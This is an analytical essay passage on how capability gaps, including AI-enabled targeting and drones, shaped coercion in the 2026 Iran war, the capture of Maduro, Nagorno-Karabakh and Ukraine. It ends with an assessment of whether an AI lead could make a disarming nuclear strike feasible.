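Iran read the document more broadly. Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026) describes it as an agreement to end the war in the region on all fronts and dates the signing to 18 June. The agreement gave negotiators 60 days, until 17 August, to settle the nuclear programme and the removal of sanctions.

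The arrangement lasted about three weeks. Trump restored the sanctions, fighting resumed in early July and the blockade returned the same month. Trump says Iran did not keep its promises, while Iranian officials say they have lost trust in the negotiations. The deal was fragile because each side could take back most of what it had given. Trump could restore sanctions with an order, and Iran could close the strait again with a few attacks. The frozen money was harder to recover once Iran had it, so Washington had a reason to delay payment and Iran had a reason to demand it early.

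### Oman and the stalemate

Iran also tried to get a recognised role in the strait without American consent. By late July its officials said talks with Oman, on the opposite shore, were progressing, according to AFP's *Iran says progress in Oman talks on Strait of Hormuz management* (2026). In August, Al-Monitor's *Iran-Oman Hormuz route talks near 'completion'* (2026) reported that the planned framework would give Iran a larger role in managing the strait. On 25 August the two foreign ministers met in Tehran and proposed a temporary joint shipping corridor and joint mine clearance, with further talks on a permanent route, according to Naharnet's *Iran and Oman hold talks on managing Strait of Hormuz* (2026).

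Such an agreement could turn a wartime threat into lasting influence, and perhaps income. Froman thought it plausible, if not likely, that ships would pay some toll or "environment fee" even if traffic recovered. But the talks had not reopened the strait on Iran's side by early December, when Iranian commanders still described it as closed.

Sources disagree about how closed the strait was. A British maritime agency recorded 263 ships in the week to 18 November, or about 38 a day, a little over a quarter of the earlier traffic. A commander of the Revolutionary Guard's navy claimed that only five or six passed each day, while Trump claimed that more oil was passing through than before the war. The energy consultancy Rystad Energy, cited in AP's *US military says it disabled another ship*, estimated that the region's oil flows returned to roughly their pre-war level of 15 to 16 million barrels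 a day in October, then fell by about 20 percent in early November. Its figures seem to include oil that Saudi Arabia pipes to the Red Sea, so the total can recover even when few ships use the strait.

Iran's leverage seems to have weakened since the spring. Some tankers sail at night without lights or location signals under US Navy protection, and producers use other routes. But Iran and its allies have also adapted. Yemen's civil war restarted in July, and attacks have since hit the Saudi pipeline several times.

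The American blockade has hurt Iran badly. The US military says it has turned back 158 merchant ships since July, and it has disabled at least 15 since April. According to *Strait of Hormuz SITREP*, AVDD's roundup of press reports, a dollar cost more than 3 million rials by the end of November, a record. President Masoud Pezeshkian said the economic war was harder to bear than the war of missiles. If he meant it, the blockade, a centuries-old naval method, put more pressure on Iran than the 13,000 precise strikes did.

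Even so, neither side had given way. In November Iran offered to reopen the strait within 48 hours if Washington met seven conditions. Shafaq News' *Iran's Rezaei rejects concessions on Strait of Hormuz* (2026) lists them:

- an end to the blockade
- the withdrawal of American forces from areas around Iran
- a halt to threats
- an end to the war on Iran and its allies
- compensation for war damage
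- the lifting of sanctions
- the release of frozen assets

Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi also wanted American guarantees that the war would not start again.

On 1 December Trump said the United States was no longer looking for an agreement "in any way, shape, or form", according to National Herald's *Trump says US no longer seeks agreement with Iran amid rising tensions*. Three days later Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's security council, said the strait would stay closed until Washington met every condition. Araghchi was more accommodating the next day, saying that talks were possible if Washington was serious and that Iran was asking only for what the June memorandum contained. But Kelanic's summary of the memorandum mentions neither compensation nor an American withdrawal. Either the memorandum contained more than her summary mentions, or Iran has since increased its demands, or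 Araghchi was offering more than Rezaei would accept.

Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu was meanwhile pressing Trump to resume the war or let Israel strike alone. Officials from the Gulf states, Pakistan and Turkey were trying to prevent both.

### Explaining the result

Kelanic thinks strength failed to coerce Iran. She argues that the war achieved none of Trump's four objectives and left Iran stronger, because its government survived and it discovered how much power it had over the strait. Her case that coercion failed is persuasive. Iran conceded a ceasefire and later signed the memorandum, but it received something in return each time, and neither agreement settled the nuclear question. Her claim that Iran came out stronger is harder to accept. Iran gained important leverage from the strait, but it lost most of its navy and its currency has collapsed.

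The American government says that the campaign succeeded because it destroyed what it set out to destroy. As brute force, it did achieve a great deal, though the damage figures come from the side that caused the damage. How long that success will last is more doubtful. In April Hegseth said that Iran could no longer build missiles or drones. In July Iran was again firing both, and on 22 November Trump said that Iranian launches had increased but had "done no damage", according to CBS News' *Iran says it will use all means to end U.S. blockade*. Iran may have been using old stocks, so the launches do not prove that its factories are working again.

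Washington treated the campaign as a means of bargaining as well as destruction. The White House said in April that it had given Trump "maximum leverage" in negotiations, and Hegseth presented it as the way to "a real deal". In December Trump said he no longer needs an agreement, which could mark a return to purely military aims or be a bargaining tactic.

Ewers and Tabatabai put more weight on politics. They write that American planners had rehearsed a closure of the strait for decades, yet the administration was not ready for it. Kelanic adds that the administration apparently expected a quick victory, through either surrender or a popular uprising. Clearer aims might well have produced a better outcome. Iran's leaders could at least have accepted a demand for their enriched uranium alone, with the government's survival assured. But Ewers and Tabatabai say this government was never likely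 to capitulate to a direct attack, which suggests that better planning would have done more to limit the war's damage than to make Iran give in.

Froman contrasts the war with the capture of Venezuela's president, a complex operation with a much more limited aim. In Iran, too, American forces did best at tasks they could finish by themselves, such as sinking a fleet. They could not make shipowners feel safe or Iranian leaders trust a promise.

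Iran may have offered more before the war than after it. If the reports about the February talks are right, fear of an attack and hope of economic relief had brought Iran close to giving up its most dangerous uranium. Carrying out the threat reduced that leverage, because Iran's leaders had less left to lose and less reason to believe the next promise. The reports come mainly from a mediator who wanted the talks to succeed, and Iran might have backed out at the last moment.

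### Software and air superiority

Maven was only one of many American advantages. The United States also had stealth bombers, aircraft carriers, satellites, the combined intelligence of two partners and years of preparation, and it quickly gained control of Iran's skies. Aircraft could then return the next day for a target they had missed. An air force with the same aircraft but slower planning might have destroyed much the same set of targets over a longer period.

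If Maven doubled the average pace, which is only a guess, the same 13,000 strikes would have taken 76 days without it. More people could have died, since Iran would have kept more launchers for longer, and the war might have been harder to sustain at home. But Iran attacked the Gulf states on the first day and shut the strait soon after the war began, so even a large gain in speed did not stop it from retaliating. The war is therefore better evidence of what fast targeting failed to prevent than of how much it achieved.

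To isolate the software's effect, researchers would need records the Pentagon has not released, such as how long each strike on a dynamic target took, how often staff rejected Maven's proposals, and how many mistakes they made with and without it. Comparing this war with an earlier one would not be enough, because the aircraft, weapons and enemy would differ too.

The war also provides little evidence about AI-controlled forces. Byman notes that the United States could clear mines, escort ships and attack Iran's remaining boats with Marines and special forces, but that Trump fears the political consequences of American deaths. Uncrewed machines could ease that fear, but they have played a small part so far. After an Iranian drone hit an American Apache helicopter, the Navy used an uncrewed boat to rescue two service members, its first use of such a vessel in combat. A large fleet of these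 boats might keep the strait open with few enough American deaths for voters to tolerate, and Iran would then lose much of its leverage. But Iran can build uncrewed boats too. In November CENTCOM said it had destroyed one that was trying to lay mines.

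## Venezuela, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine

Iran lost nearly every engagement with American forces but could still close a strait that much of the world's oil passes through. Venezuela's government had no comparable way to hurt the United States. Armenia could hit Azerbaijani cities, though not hard enough to stop an offensive. Russia and Ukraine can do each other great harm, and neither has kept a technical lead for long. These differences in the ability to harm an opponent explain the resulting terms at least as well as the size of the initial capability gap does.

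### The capture of Maduro

Early on 3 January 2026, more than 200 American special operations troops flew into Caracas and seized President Nicolás Maduro and his wife. CSIS's *The Maduro Raid* describes 150 aircraft flying from 20 bases on land and at sea, and concludes that no other country except possibly Israel could have done the same. Funk's *‘Operation Absolute Resolve’ Relied on Precise Timing, Elaborate Coordination, and Skillful Execution* reports that Venezuelan fire hit one helicopter, but no American died. CSIS's *Imagery from Venezuela Shows a Surgical Strike, Not Shock and Awe* estimates that about 75 people were killed on the ground, 32 of them Cuban bodyguards. Venezuela's defence ministry put the number at 83, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre.

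Venezuela was responsible for part of the gap. Its crews had left air-defence launchers in the open, without camouflage or decoys, even though an attack seemed imminent. Electronic warfare, and possibly a cyberattack, disrupted the command network until it was too late to react. CSIS blames years of neglect, corruption and low morale for much of these failures. The Americans destroyed only the defences they needed to clear a path for the helicopters and left many others alone. A better-run army with the same launchers might have shot down several helicopters, which could have caused the raid to fail.

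People did most of the publicly known work. According to The Aviationist (2026), General Caine said that American intelligence had learned where Maduro travelled, what he ate and what he wore, which fits earlier reports of CIA teams inside the country. Some of the aircraft were drones, which people flew remotely.

The role of AI is much less clear. In February the Wall Street Journal, in a report carried by To Vima, cited unnamed people who said the military had used Claude in the operation through Palantir. They did not say what Claude did. Anthropic would not comment on any specific operation, and Reuters could not immediately verify the report.

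A federal appeals ruling in September 2026 drew new attention to the reported use of Claude in the US operation against Maduro. Martínez Sánchez, in *Revelan que Estados Unidos utilizó inteligencia artificial para la operación contra Maduro*, writes that the ruling revealed this use. But RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) explains that Anthropic had itself put press reports about the raid into the court record, so the ruling may add little to what newspapers had already said. Martínez Sánchez also acknowledges that the ruling does not specify whether Claude helped to find Maduro, identify threats or coordinate troops.

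The claim in Lrytas' *D. Trumpui operaciją Venesueloje padėjo suorganizuoti dirbtinis intelektas* (2026) is weaker still. The headline says AI helped organise the Venezuela operation, but the article reports only that Trump consulted the chatbot Grok beforehand. It relies on another newspaper's account of a Time magazine story.

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's contract terms allowed the Pentagon to analyze foreign intelligence with the model, a plausible use in a manhunt. But Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used the model, so the terms do not prove what happened. At most, the raid is evidence about an AI-assisted force, and its success does not show that the AI mattered.

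### What Venezuela's new leader conceded

In the months before the United States captured Maduro, it tried to coerce him. It struck boats it suspected of smuggling drugs, seized oil tankers and threatened to cut off oil revenue, as War on the Rocks recounts, but Maduro stayed in office. Capturing him was brute force because it did not need his consent.

The rest of the government survived the raid. American aircraft did not strike the regular forces or their headquarters, perhaps to signal limited aims, or perhaps because Washington expected to need the army to keep order. Maduro's vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, became acting president. Trump said a second wave of strikes was ready and that she would pay "a very big price, probably bigger than Maduro" if she did not do what was right.

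Washington had little choice but to work through Rodríguez. The Modern War Institute at West Point describes ways to "run" Venezuela ranging from an American occupation to a guardianship through a compliant local government. An occupation needs an army in place, and the MIT Security Studies Program's *Making sense of the US military operation in Venezuela* notes that the United States had not assembled one. It could punish Rodríguez but could not replace her whole administration.

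Rodríguez made concessions quickly. Within a month she had signed a law giving foreign companies more rights over Venezuelan oil and released hundreds of political prisoners, according to Michigan Public (2026). PBS reported that the Trump administration announced it would control the revenue from future oil exports, and Rodríguez said the money would go into two national funds. She later handed over Alex Saab, a former minister close to Maduro, and partly opened the electricity sector to private investors. In return, according to Egypt Independent, Washington lifted its personal sanctions on her and supported measures to help the economy recover.

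Rodríguez has been much slower to make concessions that might lose her the presidency. Hours after the raid, the high court, which is loyal to the ruling party, called Maduro's absence "temporary", which removed the need for an early election (The Boston Globe, 2026). In April she announced the end of the amnesty programme. It had freed 8,616 people, but between 473 and 670 political prisoners were still in custody, according to figures collected by the consultancy Dyami. In October she promised elections and said that the country's political horizon could not be measured "with a date on the calendar". By mid-November she had not set a date (The Rio Times, *Venezuela's Leader Leaves Her Candidacy Open*, 2026).

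The earlier comparison between defying and complying fits this pattern. Suppose another American strike would do Rodríguez 20 units of harm, and she puts the chance of one at 0.5 if she defies Washington and 0.1 if she complies. Complying then reduces her expected harm by (0.5 − 0.1) × 20 = 8. If control over oil terms is worth 3 to her and she would have a 0.9 chance of keeping it by refusing, refusing gains her only 2.7, so she should give way. If the presidency is worth 15 and she has the same chance of keeping it, refusing gains her 13.5, which is more than 8, so the same threat is too weak. Leaving office might also make her less safe, because a successor could prosecute her.

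It is also unclear how much Washington wants an election. Secretary of State Marco Rubio says he supports a democratic transition, but Trump dismissed the opposition leader María Corina Machado after the raid. In October he suggested that Venezuela become the 51st American state, according to MercoPress' *Soy la persona adecuada* (2026). The State Department has said that Rodríguez should leave the presidency in 2027 under a plan the government is negotiating with part of the opposition. If she refuses, Washington will have to decide whether it cares enough to strike again. Until then, the lack of an election date may reflect American indifference as much as Venezuelan resistance.

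The raid was brute force that made later coercion possible. It showed Rodríguez that the threat to her was real, and the United States gave her a reason to comply by leaving her in power and rewarding her. Iran's leaders had less reason to comply and more means to retaliate. The Washington Examiner's *Iran stands victorious* (2026), an opinion piece, says "the Venezuelan scenario" never materialised there.

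### Nagorno-Karabakh

Nagorno-Karabakh is a mountainous region inside Azerbaijan's internationally recognised borders. Ethnic Armenians had controlled it and several surrounding districts since a war in the early 1990s. On 27 September 2020 Azerbaijan attacked to take the territory back, and won within 44 days.

Azerbaijan had spent years of oil revenue on modern weapons, including drones. The Turkish-made Bayraktar TB2 is a small propeller aircraft that carries guided bombs and stays aloft for many hours while its crew watches from the ground. The Israeli-made Harop is a loitering munition, a flying bomb that circles until it finds a target and dives into it. Azerbaijan also converted old An-2 biplanes to fly without pilots and sent them over the front as bait. Armenian batteries that fired or switched on their radars gave away their positions.

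Many Armenian air-defence systems were Soviet designs meant for larger, faster aircraft, and their crews struggled to detect small drones. With those defences weakened, Azerbaijani drones could attack tanks, guns and supply trucks far behind the front, and direct artillery fire onto other targets.

Humans operated most of these systems. The Harop was a partial exception because it could home in on a radar signal without an operator steering it. Recognising a radar is much easier than telling a soldier from a farmer on a video feed, so the war provides little evidence of how AI-controlled weapons would handle harder choices.

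How much the drones contributed to Azerbaijan's victory is disputed. Azerbaijan published many videos of successful strikes, which made it look as if drones were winning the war by themselves. But governments rarely publish their misses, and artillery destroyed some of the vehicles that appeared in drone footage. The war turned when Azerbaijani infantry captured the hilltop town of Shusha after climbing wooded slopes in weather that hampered the drones. Nearly 3,000 Azerbaijani soldiers died, compared with about 3,800 on the Armenian side, and Azerbaijan would presumably have lost far fewer if drones had done most of the fighting.

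The TB2's later record supports the sceptics. In the first weeks of Russia's invasion in 2022, Ukrainian TB2s destroyed Russian vehicles and air-defence launchers. Once Russia had organised its air defences and jamming, the TB2 could barely operate over the front, and Ukraine largely stopped flying it there. The drones still made a large difference in the six-week war of 2020, because without them Azerbaijan's infantry would have advanced more slowly against intact artillery and reserves. But their success depended on Armenia's weak defences and on soldiers who could take the ground.

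Armenian forces retaliated with missiles and rockets that killed dozens of civilians in the cities of Ganja and Barda, but Azerbaijan, which cared a great deal about the territory, kept advancing.

Armenia accepted a Russian-brokered ceasefire on 10 November, two days after Azerbaijan announced the fall of Shusha. Azerbaijan kept the land it had taken, and Armenia agreed to hand over three more districts within weeks. About 1,960 Russian peacekeepers deployed for an initial five years to protect what remained of the Armenian enclave and the Lachin corridor, its road to Armenia. The agreement did not address the enclave's final status.

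The Armenians had little means of defending the rest, so those terms were probably better than they could have obtained without Russia. Azerbaijan had reason to avoid fighting Russia, a much larger power and Armenia's military ally, so Russia's involvement made it riskier for Azerbaijan to continue the war.

The Russian peacekeepers' protection of Nagorno-Karabakh lasted less than three years. From December 2022 Azerbaijan blocked the Lachin corridor, and the enclave ran short of food and medicine. On 19 September 2023 Azerbaijani forces attacked, and within about a day the local authorities agreed to disarm and disband their troops. The peacekeepers did not stop the offensive. Azerbaijan promised the residents equal rights, but more than 100,000 people, nearly the whole population, fled to Armenia.

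This is close to Fearon's commitment problem. After 2020 Azerbaijan was strong enough to demand more, and its promise not to depended on Russia as guarantor, whose army was by then occupied with the war in Ukraine. The Armenians were not necessarily wrong to sign, since they might have lost the enclave at once if they had refused. The residents' flight also illustrates the assurance problem, because they could no longer defend themselves and few were willing to rely on Azerbaijan's word.

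Azerbaijan's blockade, which closed a road, is a reason for caution in attributing Nagorno-Karabakh's collapse to technology. Hunger, isolation and the loss of a protector had weakened the enclave for nine months before the final attack. Drones helped create the military imbalance in 2020, but Azerbaijan exploited it in 2023 partly through the blockade.

### The drone war in Ukraine

Neither side in Ukraine has had a lead like Azerbaijan's for long. Both use huge numbers of small attack drones that pilots steer by video. Roman Kostenko, a member of Ukraine's parliament, estimated in early 2025 that drones caused about 70 percent of all deaths and injuries in the war. But researchers at the Royal United Services Institute in London estimated at about the same time that 60 to 80 percent of Ukraine's small attack drones never reached their targets.

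Russian jamming is one reason, and it had already made more expensive weapons less effective. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, told Congress in 2024 that a satellite-guided artillery shell called Excalibur hit about 70 percent of its targets when Ukraine first used it, but only 6 percent six weeks later. At that rate, Ukraine would have needed almost 12 times as many shells for the same number of hits.

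Each new way around jamming led to new countermeasures. In 2024 Russia began using drones controlled through a thin optical cable that trails behind them, which leaves no radio signal to jam. Ukraine soon built its own. Both sides hung nets over roads and positions and hunted drone pilots. Terminal guidance, the software that steers a drone through the last stretch of its flight, offered another way around jamming. The high hit rates that CSIS reported apply only to drones with terminal guidance, not to the average drone at the front.

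Russia has comparable software in its V2U drones. Neither side can easily keep its software secret, because each collects the other's wreckage every day and both buy many of the same commercial parts. The software also does not need rare hardware. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) reports that Ukraine is using models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest large language models. Ukraine's models run on small computers roughly 14 times less powerful than one of Nvidia's advanced data-centre chips.

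Ukraine has also taken positions and prisoners without sending infantry forward. In July 2025 its 3rd Assault Brigade said it had done this in the Kharkiv region, using small aerial drones and a ground robot carrying explosives to hit a Russian dugout. According to the brigade, the surviving soldiers held up a sign saying they wanted to surrender as another robot approached, and a drone led them to Ukrainian lines. Zelenskyy announced a similar capture in April 2026. These are Ukrainian accounts of small actions, and human operators were controlling at least some of the machines.

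Both countries can also strike far behind the front. Russia fires missiles and long-range drones at Ukrainian cities and power stations. In June 2025, Ukraine attacked air bases that housed heavy bombers with 117 drones launched from trucks hidden inside Russia. Four years into the war, none of these methods had made either government accept the other's terms.

### How long a lead has to last

A government under pressure has little reason to make a permanent concession when its enemy's advantage is temporary. Suppose that a disputed territory is worth 100 to it. A settlement today would let it keep only 10, but it expects to keep 50 once it has copied or countered the enemy's new weapon. Until then, it would lose 4 a month in damage and territory by holding out.

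If the enemy's lead will last six weeks, holding out is worth 50 − 6 = 44, so the government should refuse any offer below 44. The lead has improved the enemy's bargaining position by only 6. If the lead will last ten months, holding out is worth 10, which is no better than settling now. Any lead longer than that gives the government good reason to settle at once.

The example assumes that the enemy cannot win before its lead runs out. Azerbaijan won in 44 days, about as long as Excalibur took to lose most of its accuracy. The raid on Caracas was over in hours, too quickly for Venezuela to learn from it. The outcome therefore depends on how long it takes to counter an advantage, compared with how long it takes to turn that advantage into a result the loser cannot reverse. Armenia had no time to rebuild its air defences during the war, whereas Ukraine had room to retreat, its own workshops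 and foreign suppliers.

A temporary lead can also make war more likely. The leading side knows its position will get worse, so it may attack while it is still ahead, much as a declining power does in Fearon's model. Its opponent may refuse to negotiate because it expects to catch up, perhaps sooner than it actually will.

One side could still keep a lasting advantage through a series of short leads if it fielded each new weapon before its opponent had countered the last one. Neither side has managed this in Ukraine, because the lead has switched between them too often. A country whose AI let it design and test weapons much faster than its rivals might manage it, but it would also have to mass-produce the weapons and get them to the front.

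### Rich and poor

According to *From Sling and Stone to Autonomous Drone*, an article in a Georgetown University journal, several scholars, including T.X. Hammes, Paul Scharre and Sarah Kreps, expect autonomous weapons to favour the poorer side. They argue that swarms of cheap drones can overwhelm a few expensive weapons. A rich state also has more easily recognised targets, such as tanks, ships and power stations, while insurgents look like civilians. A group that cares less about killing bystanders can also use unreliable machines that a democracy might reject.

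Cost comparisons support this view when the defender has only expensive weapons. A Shahed, the Iranian-designed attack drone that Russia uses, costs an estimated $20,000 to $50,000, while a Patriot interceptor costs around $4 million. At $35,000 per drone, the defender would spend more than 100 times as much as the attacker. That might still be worthwhile to save a power station, but not against hundreds of drones a night.

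The cost ratio can reverse, however. Ukraine has developed small interceptor drones that cost a few thousand dollars each. If one costs $3,000 and brings down a Shahed half the time, the defender spends $6,000 on average to destroy a $35,000 weapon. Defenders have overcome this kind of advantage before. In the late nineteenth century, some French strategists thought that small, cheap torpedo boats would end the dominance of large British warships. Navies responded with nets, quick-firing guns and a new type of ship, the destroyer.

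Diminishing returns are another reason to expect the poor to benefit. *From Sling and Stone to Autonomous Drone* treats them as one of the main uncertainties. If spending ten times as much does not buy ten times the effect, a small budget buys more effect per dollar. Returns do seem to diminish against a single unprotected vehicle. With a hit rate of 15 percent, ten drones have an 80 percent chance of hitting it at least once, and ten more raise that only to 96 percent. With terminal guidance and a hit rate of 75 percent, two drones already have a 94 percent chance.

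Defences can instead favour the richer side. If a ship can shoot down 20 drones in one attack, a salvo of 20 achieves nothing, but a salvo of 40 gets 20 through. The side that can afford the larger salvo then gains more from each extra drone. Autonomy may therefore help a poor army ambush vehicles, but also help a rich one break through a defended position.

Surveillance probably favours the richer side. Mistaken identifications matter less when a drone is only taking pictures, so armies can trust software to watch sooner than they can trust it to kill. A government can patrol roads for smuggled parts and hidden bombs without risking soldiers, and it can afford the computers to sort through the video. Insurgents can use surveillance too, but they gain less from it because government offices are already easy to find. Cheap surveillance could also keep insurgents from acquiring drones, because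 workshops and shipments are easier to spot than men with rifles. It would not reveal who is loyal to whom, which was the harder problem in Pakistan.

Computing power looks like a smaller obstacle than it once did, because a poor country can guide a drone with small models like those used in Ukraine, without a giant data centre. Relevant data may be scarcer. Gupta and Reddie describe a dataset of Chinese origin built to train software to find the radars and missile launchers on American and allied destroyers. A state can gather thousands of such images, but a guerrilla group would probably have to borrow or buy them.

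Kallenborn argues in *Swords and Shields* that the data matter because software that recognises a tank on a sunny day may miss one in fog, in snow or behind a tree. Defenders can exploit this because they know the ground and can alter it. He also expects defensive machines to be cheaper, since many do not have to move. Even a large military can field a badly flawed machine. Russia sent its uncrewed Uran-9 combat vehicle to Syria, where it had trouble spotting enemies more than 1.25 miles away and could not use its sensors or weapons while moving.

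Cheap autonomous weapons probably help a weaker state with factories, engineers and territory more than they help a guerrilla group, and they help such a state more in resisting than in extracting concessions. Ukraine can inflict heavy losses for each kilometre Russia advances, but making Russia withdraw is much harder. Skill also matters a good deal. Venezuela left its Russian-made Buk air-defence missiles standing in the open, and the same army might have done no better with a large stock of cheap drones.

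## Whether an AI lead could disarm a nuclear state

Ukraine and Iran have both hurt stronger opponents without being able to destroy those opponents' cities. A state with second-strike capability poses a greater threat, because enough of its nuclear weapons would survive an attack to inflict unacceptable damage in return. It can lose every battle at the front and still refuse a demand that threatens its survival. A capability gap therefore gives full coercive power over such a state only if the stronger side can prevent retaliation. A lead large enough to prevent retaliation by every nuclear-armed opponent would be a decisive strategic advantage.

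The earlier example of the province shows how small the risk of nuclear retaliation would have to be. The strong side wins with probability 0.9 and loses 0.02 in the fighting, so without nuclear weapons war is worth 0.88 to it. Suppose it values a city at ten times the province. War is then worthwhile only if the chance of losing a city is below about 9 percent. If it values a city at a hundred times the province, the chance must be below about 0.9 percent. Better conventional forces hardly change this, since even certain victory would raise the first threshold only to about 10 percent.

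Nuclear weapons protect the weaker state less in minor disputes, where threats to use them are hard to believe. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, expects them to keep protecting states' core interests but to leave many other issues that states could fight over.

### Six requirements and their price

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a large lead in AI could make a disarming strike practical by the mid-2030s. He works on AI policy at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, and assumes that either the United States or China is well ahead. The attacker would have to do six things in the same operation:

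- stop the target from launching its missiles on warning, before the first warhead lands
- find and destroy its missile submarines within minutes
- find and destroy its mobile launchers
- hit every missile silo almost directly
- shoot down any missiles that survive
- overcome its own leaders' reluctance to use nuclear weapons

Pimpale thinks that cost, rather than physics, has kept effective missile defences out of reach. If a nuclear missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender must spend ten dollars for every dollar the attacker spends on missiles. If the interceptor costs only $100,000, the defender spends ten cents for each of the attacker's dollars, and building interceptors becomes the better investment.

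These prices are illustrative and differ by a factor of 100, whereas he forecasts that AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper. A tenfold cut would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, at which point the two sides would spend the same. His longer analysis, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, estimates that an American ground-based interceptor could fall from about $70 million to $3 million, but he thinks an efficient manufacturer could achieve a fourfold cut without AI.

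The example also assumes one interceptor per missile. A missile may carry eight warheads, and if the defence fires four interceptors at each warhead, it needs 32. At $100,000 apiece these cost $3.2 million, so the $1 million missile is again cheaper than the defence against it, unless the defence hits the missile before it releases its warheads.

Pimpale's evidence that hardware could get cheaper includes the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development takes 28 to 48 percent of their spending, and administration and sales take another 21 or 22 percent. If AI eliminated all of these costs, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. For a tenfold reduction, the cost of technicians, materials and components would also have to fall by roughly 70 to 80 percent. Pimpale argues that components would get cheaper for the same reasons. A star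 tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is facing, can sell for over $100,000 although its parts may cost a few thousand. The tenfold saving is still a forecast, and Pimpale doubts how far AI can help with mass production, which depends on know-how that factory staff rarely write down.

### Finding submarines

Pimpale acknowledges that no country today can plausibly find all of another's missile submarines, but he proposes combining several methods to do it. Radar satellites can sometimes see the wake of a moving submarine. Laser satellites can detect a submarine within about 200 metres of the surface, though not through cloud. Underwater drones could follow submarines after another system found them. He thinks a country with a large enough AI lead could build the whole system in two to four years.

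Independent specialists are much more doubtful. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI. He found that only AI applied to passive sonar, which listens without emitting sound, can improve detection. He calls the gains "evolutionary rather than revolutionary" and considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, expects new technology to protect these submarines more than it endangers them over the next 20 years.

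Some of the obstacles are physical. A submarine's magnetic signature weakens with the cube of distance, so doubling the distance leaves only an eighth of the signal. Pimpale mentions a Chinese detector from 2017 that could reportedly sense a submarine 6 kilometres away. Such a detector covers about 113 square kilometres, while American submarines can hide in tens of millions of square kilometres. Watching just 10 million of those would take nearly 90,000 detectors. Better software also cannot remove the trade-off between missing real submarines and raising false alarms, which Stefanick regards as a fundamental limit.

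Missile submarines used to be easier to find. In the 1980s the United States probably knew where most Soviet ones were, thanks to underwater microphones, tapped cables and attack submarines that trailed them. Submarines have since become quieter, and occasionally collide because their crews cannot hear one another. The United States also has fewer attack submarines to trail them with, down from 96 in 1985 to 50 in 2022.

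The main disagreement is over how evenly the technology will spread. Stefanick expects the United States, China and Russia to improve their sensors in parallel, which favours the side protecting submarines in its own waters. Pimpale replies that an AI lead could put one side many years ahead. If so, part of Stefanick's argument fails, but the ocean's noise and size would still make submarines harder to find.

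*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, describes an illustrative scenario in which AI speeds up undersea sensing research tenfold by 2030. The field would then make a century's progress by 2040, while some submarines now planned were still entering service. The paper reports no confirmed breakthrough. An article from City St George's, a London university, goes further and suggests that the oceans may become transparent to sensors by the 2030s. The studies of known technology are better evidence than either, but they cannot rule out a future invention.

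### Launchers, silos and the first ten minutes

Mobile launchers are easier to find because they are large trucks on roads. Commercial radar satellites can already image moving trucks, but radar satellites pass over a given area only about every half hour, and a launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour can travel 20 kilometres in that time. The United States plans to launch the first satellites of a new tracking network in 2028, and Pimpale thinks a country could build continuous coverage without any lead in AI.

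Russia and China, which both have such launchers, could respond within months. They could cover remote roads with metal mesh to block radar, lay cloth on top to block cameras, and use decoy trucks to make the attacker waste missiles. The attacker might then use lasers to look for exhaust fumes, and the defender might seal the covered roads or switch to electric trucks. By then the defender would have something like the expensive shelter network that the United States considered for its MX missile and abandoned in the 1980s. The launchers might survive, but hiding missiles this way would no longer be cheap.

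Pimpale considers a surprise attack the most feasible kind because in peacetime the launchers sit in garrisons at known locations. A submarine close to the coast could fire a missile on a low path that travels 2,000 kilometres in about ten minutes. He estimates that leaders would need at least 15 minutes to assess the warning and order retaliation. Killing them might delay retaliation by another ten minutes, but he calls this a very rough guess because no country discloses how it passes on the authority to launch. It would also remove the people who could surrender or order their remaining submarines not to fire.

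Silos are at known locations, so destroying them depends mainly on accuracy. Some short- and medium-range missiles can land half their warheads within 50 metres of the target, but no intercontinental missile in service is that accurate. With 50-metre accuracy, a 5-kiloton warhead could destroy a silo, and with 10- to 15-metre accuracy, 0.3 kilotons would be enough. A 1986 study modelled an attack on American silos with 500-kiloton warheads and estimated 2.2 to 14.9 million deaths from fallout alone. Pimpale thinks a strike with very small warheads might kill tens of thousands, which leaders might find easier to accept.

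### Shooting down what is left

The attacker's missile defence has to make up for every failure in the earlier steps. The United States has 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, each with about a 55 percent chance of a hit. One surviving submarine might fire 10 to 20 missiles with up to eight warheads each, or 80 to 160 warheads if fully loaded. If each interceptor were fired at a different warhead, the defence would stop about 24 of them.

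Pimpale imagines around 100,000 interceptors in orbit for about $20 billion, or $200,000 each. *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Stein, Lewis and Lair, 2026) estimates that space-based defences would need from several thousand to tens of thousands of interceptors and initially cost tens to hundreds of billions of dollars. Pimpale's system is therefore larger than any in that range, but its price is near the bottom. The paper adds that the owner must keep replacing satellites as they fall out of orbit, and that Russia and China could easily deploy highly effective countermeasures. If satellites lasted five years, replacing them would cost $4 billion a year at Pimpale's price. A superpower could afford that, so his low price and the countermeasures are bigger problems than replacement.

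Even a very good defence may be too weak. Suppose 40 warheads survive the first strike, each aimed at a city, and the defence stops each one independently with 95 percent probability. The chance that at least one city is hit is 87 percent. If the defence stops each warhead with 99 percent probability, the chance is still 33 percent. The defence would have to stop about 99.8 percent of warheads to bring the risk below the 9 percent in the first example. Pimpale accepts that no defence could plausibly stop an intact arsenal and claims only that a defence might stop a few dozen warheads.

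### Better hiding

AI may also help a state hide its nuclear forces. RAND researcher Edward Geist argues that AI could improve military deception enough to act as a "fog of war machine" (summarised in Lonergan 2025, *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*). Nuclear deterrence would then hold because an attacker could never be sure what it was looking at.

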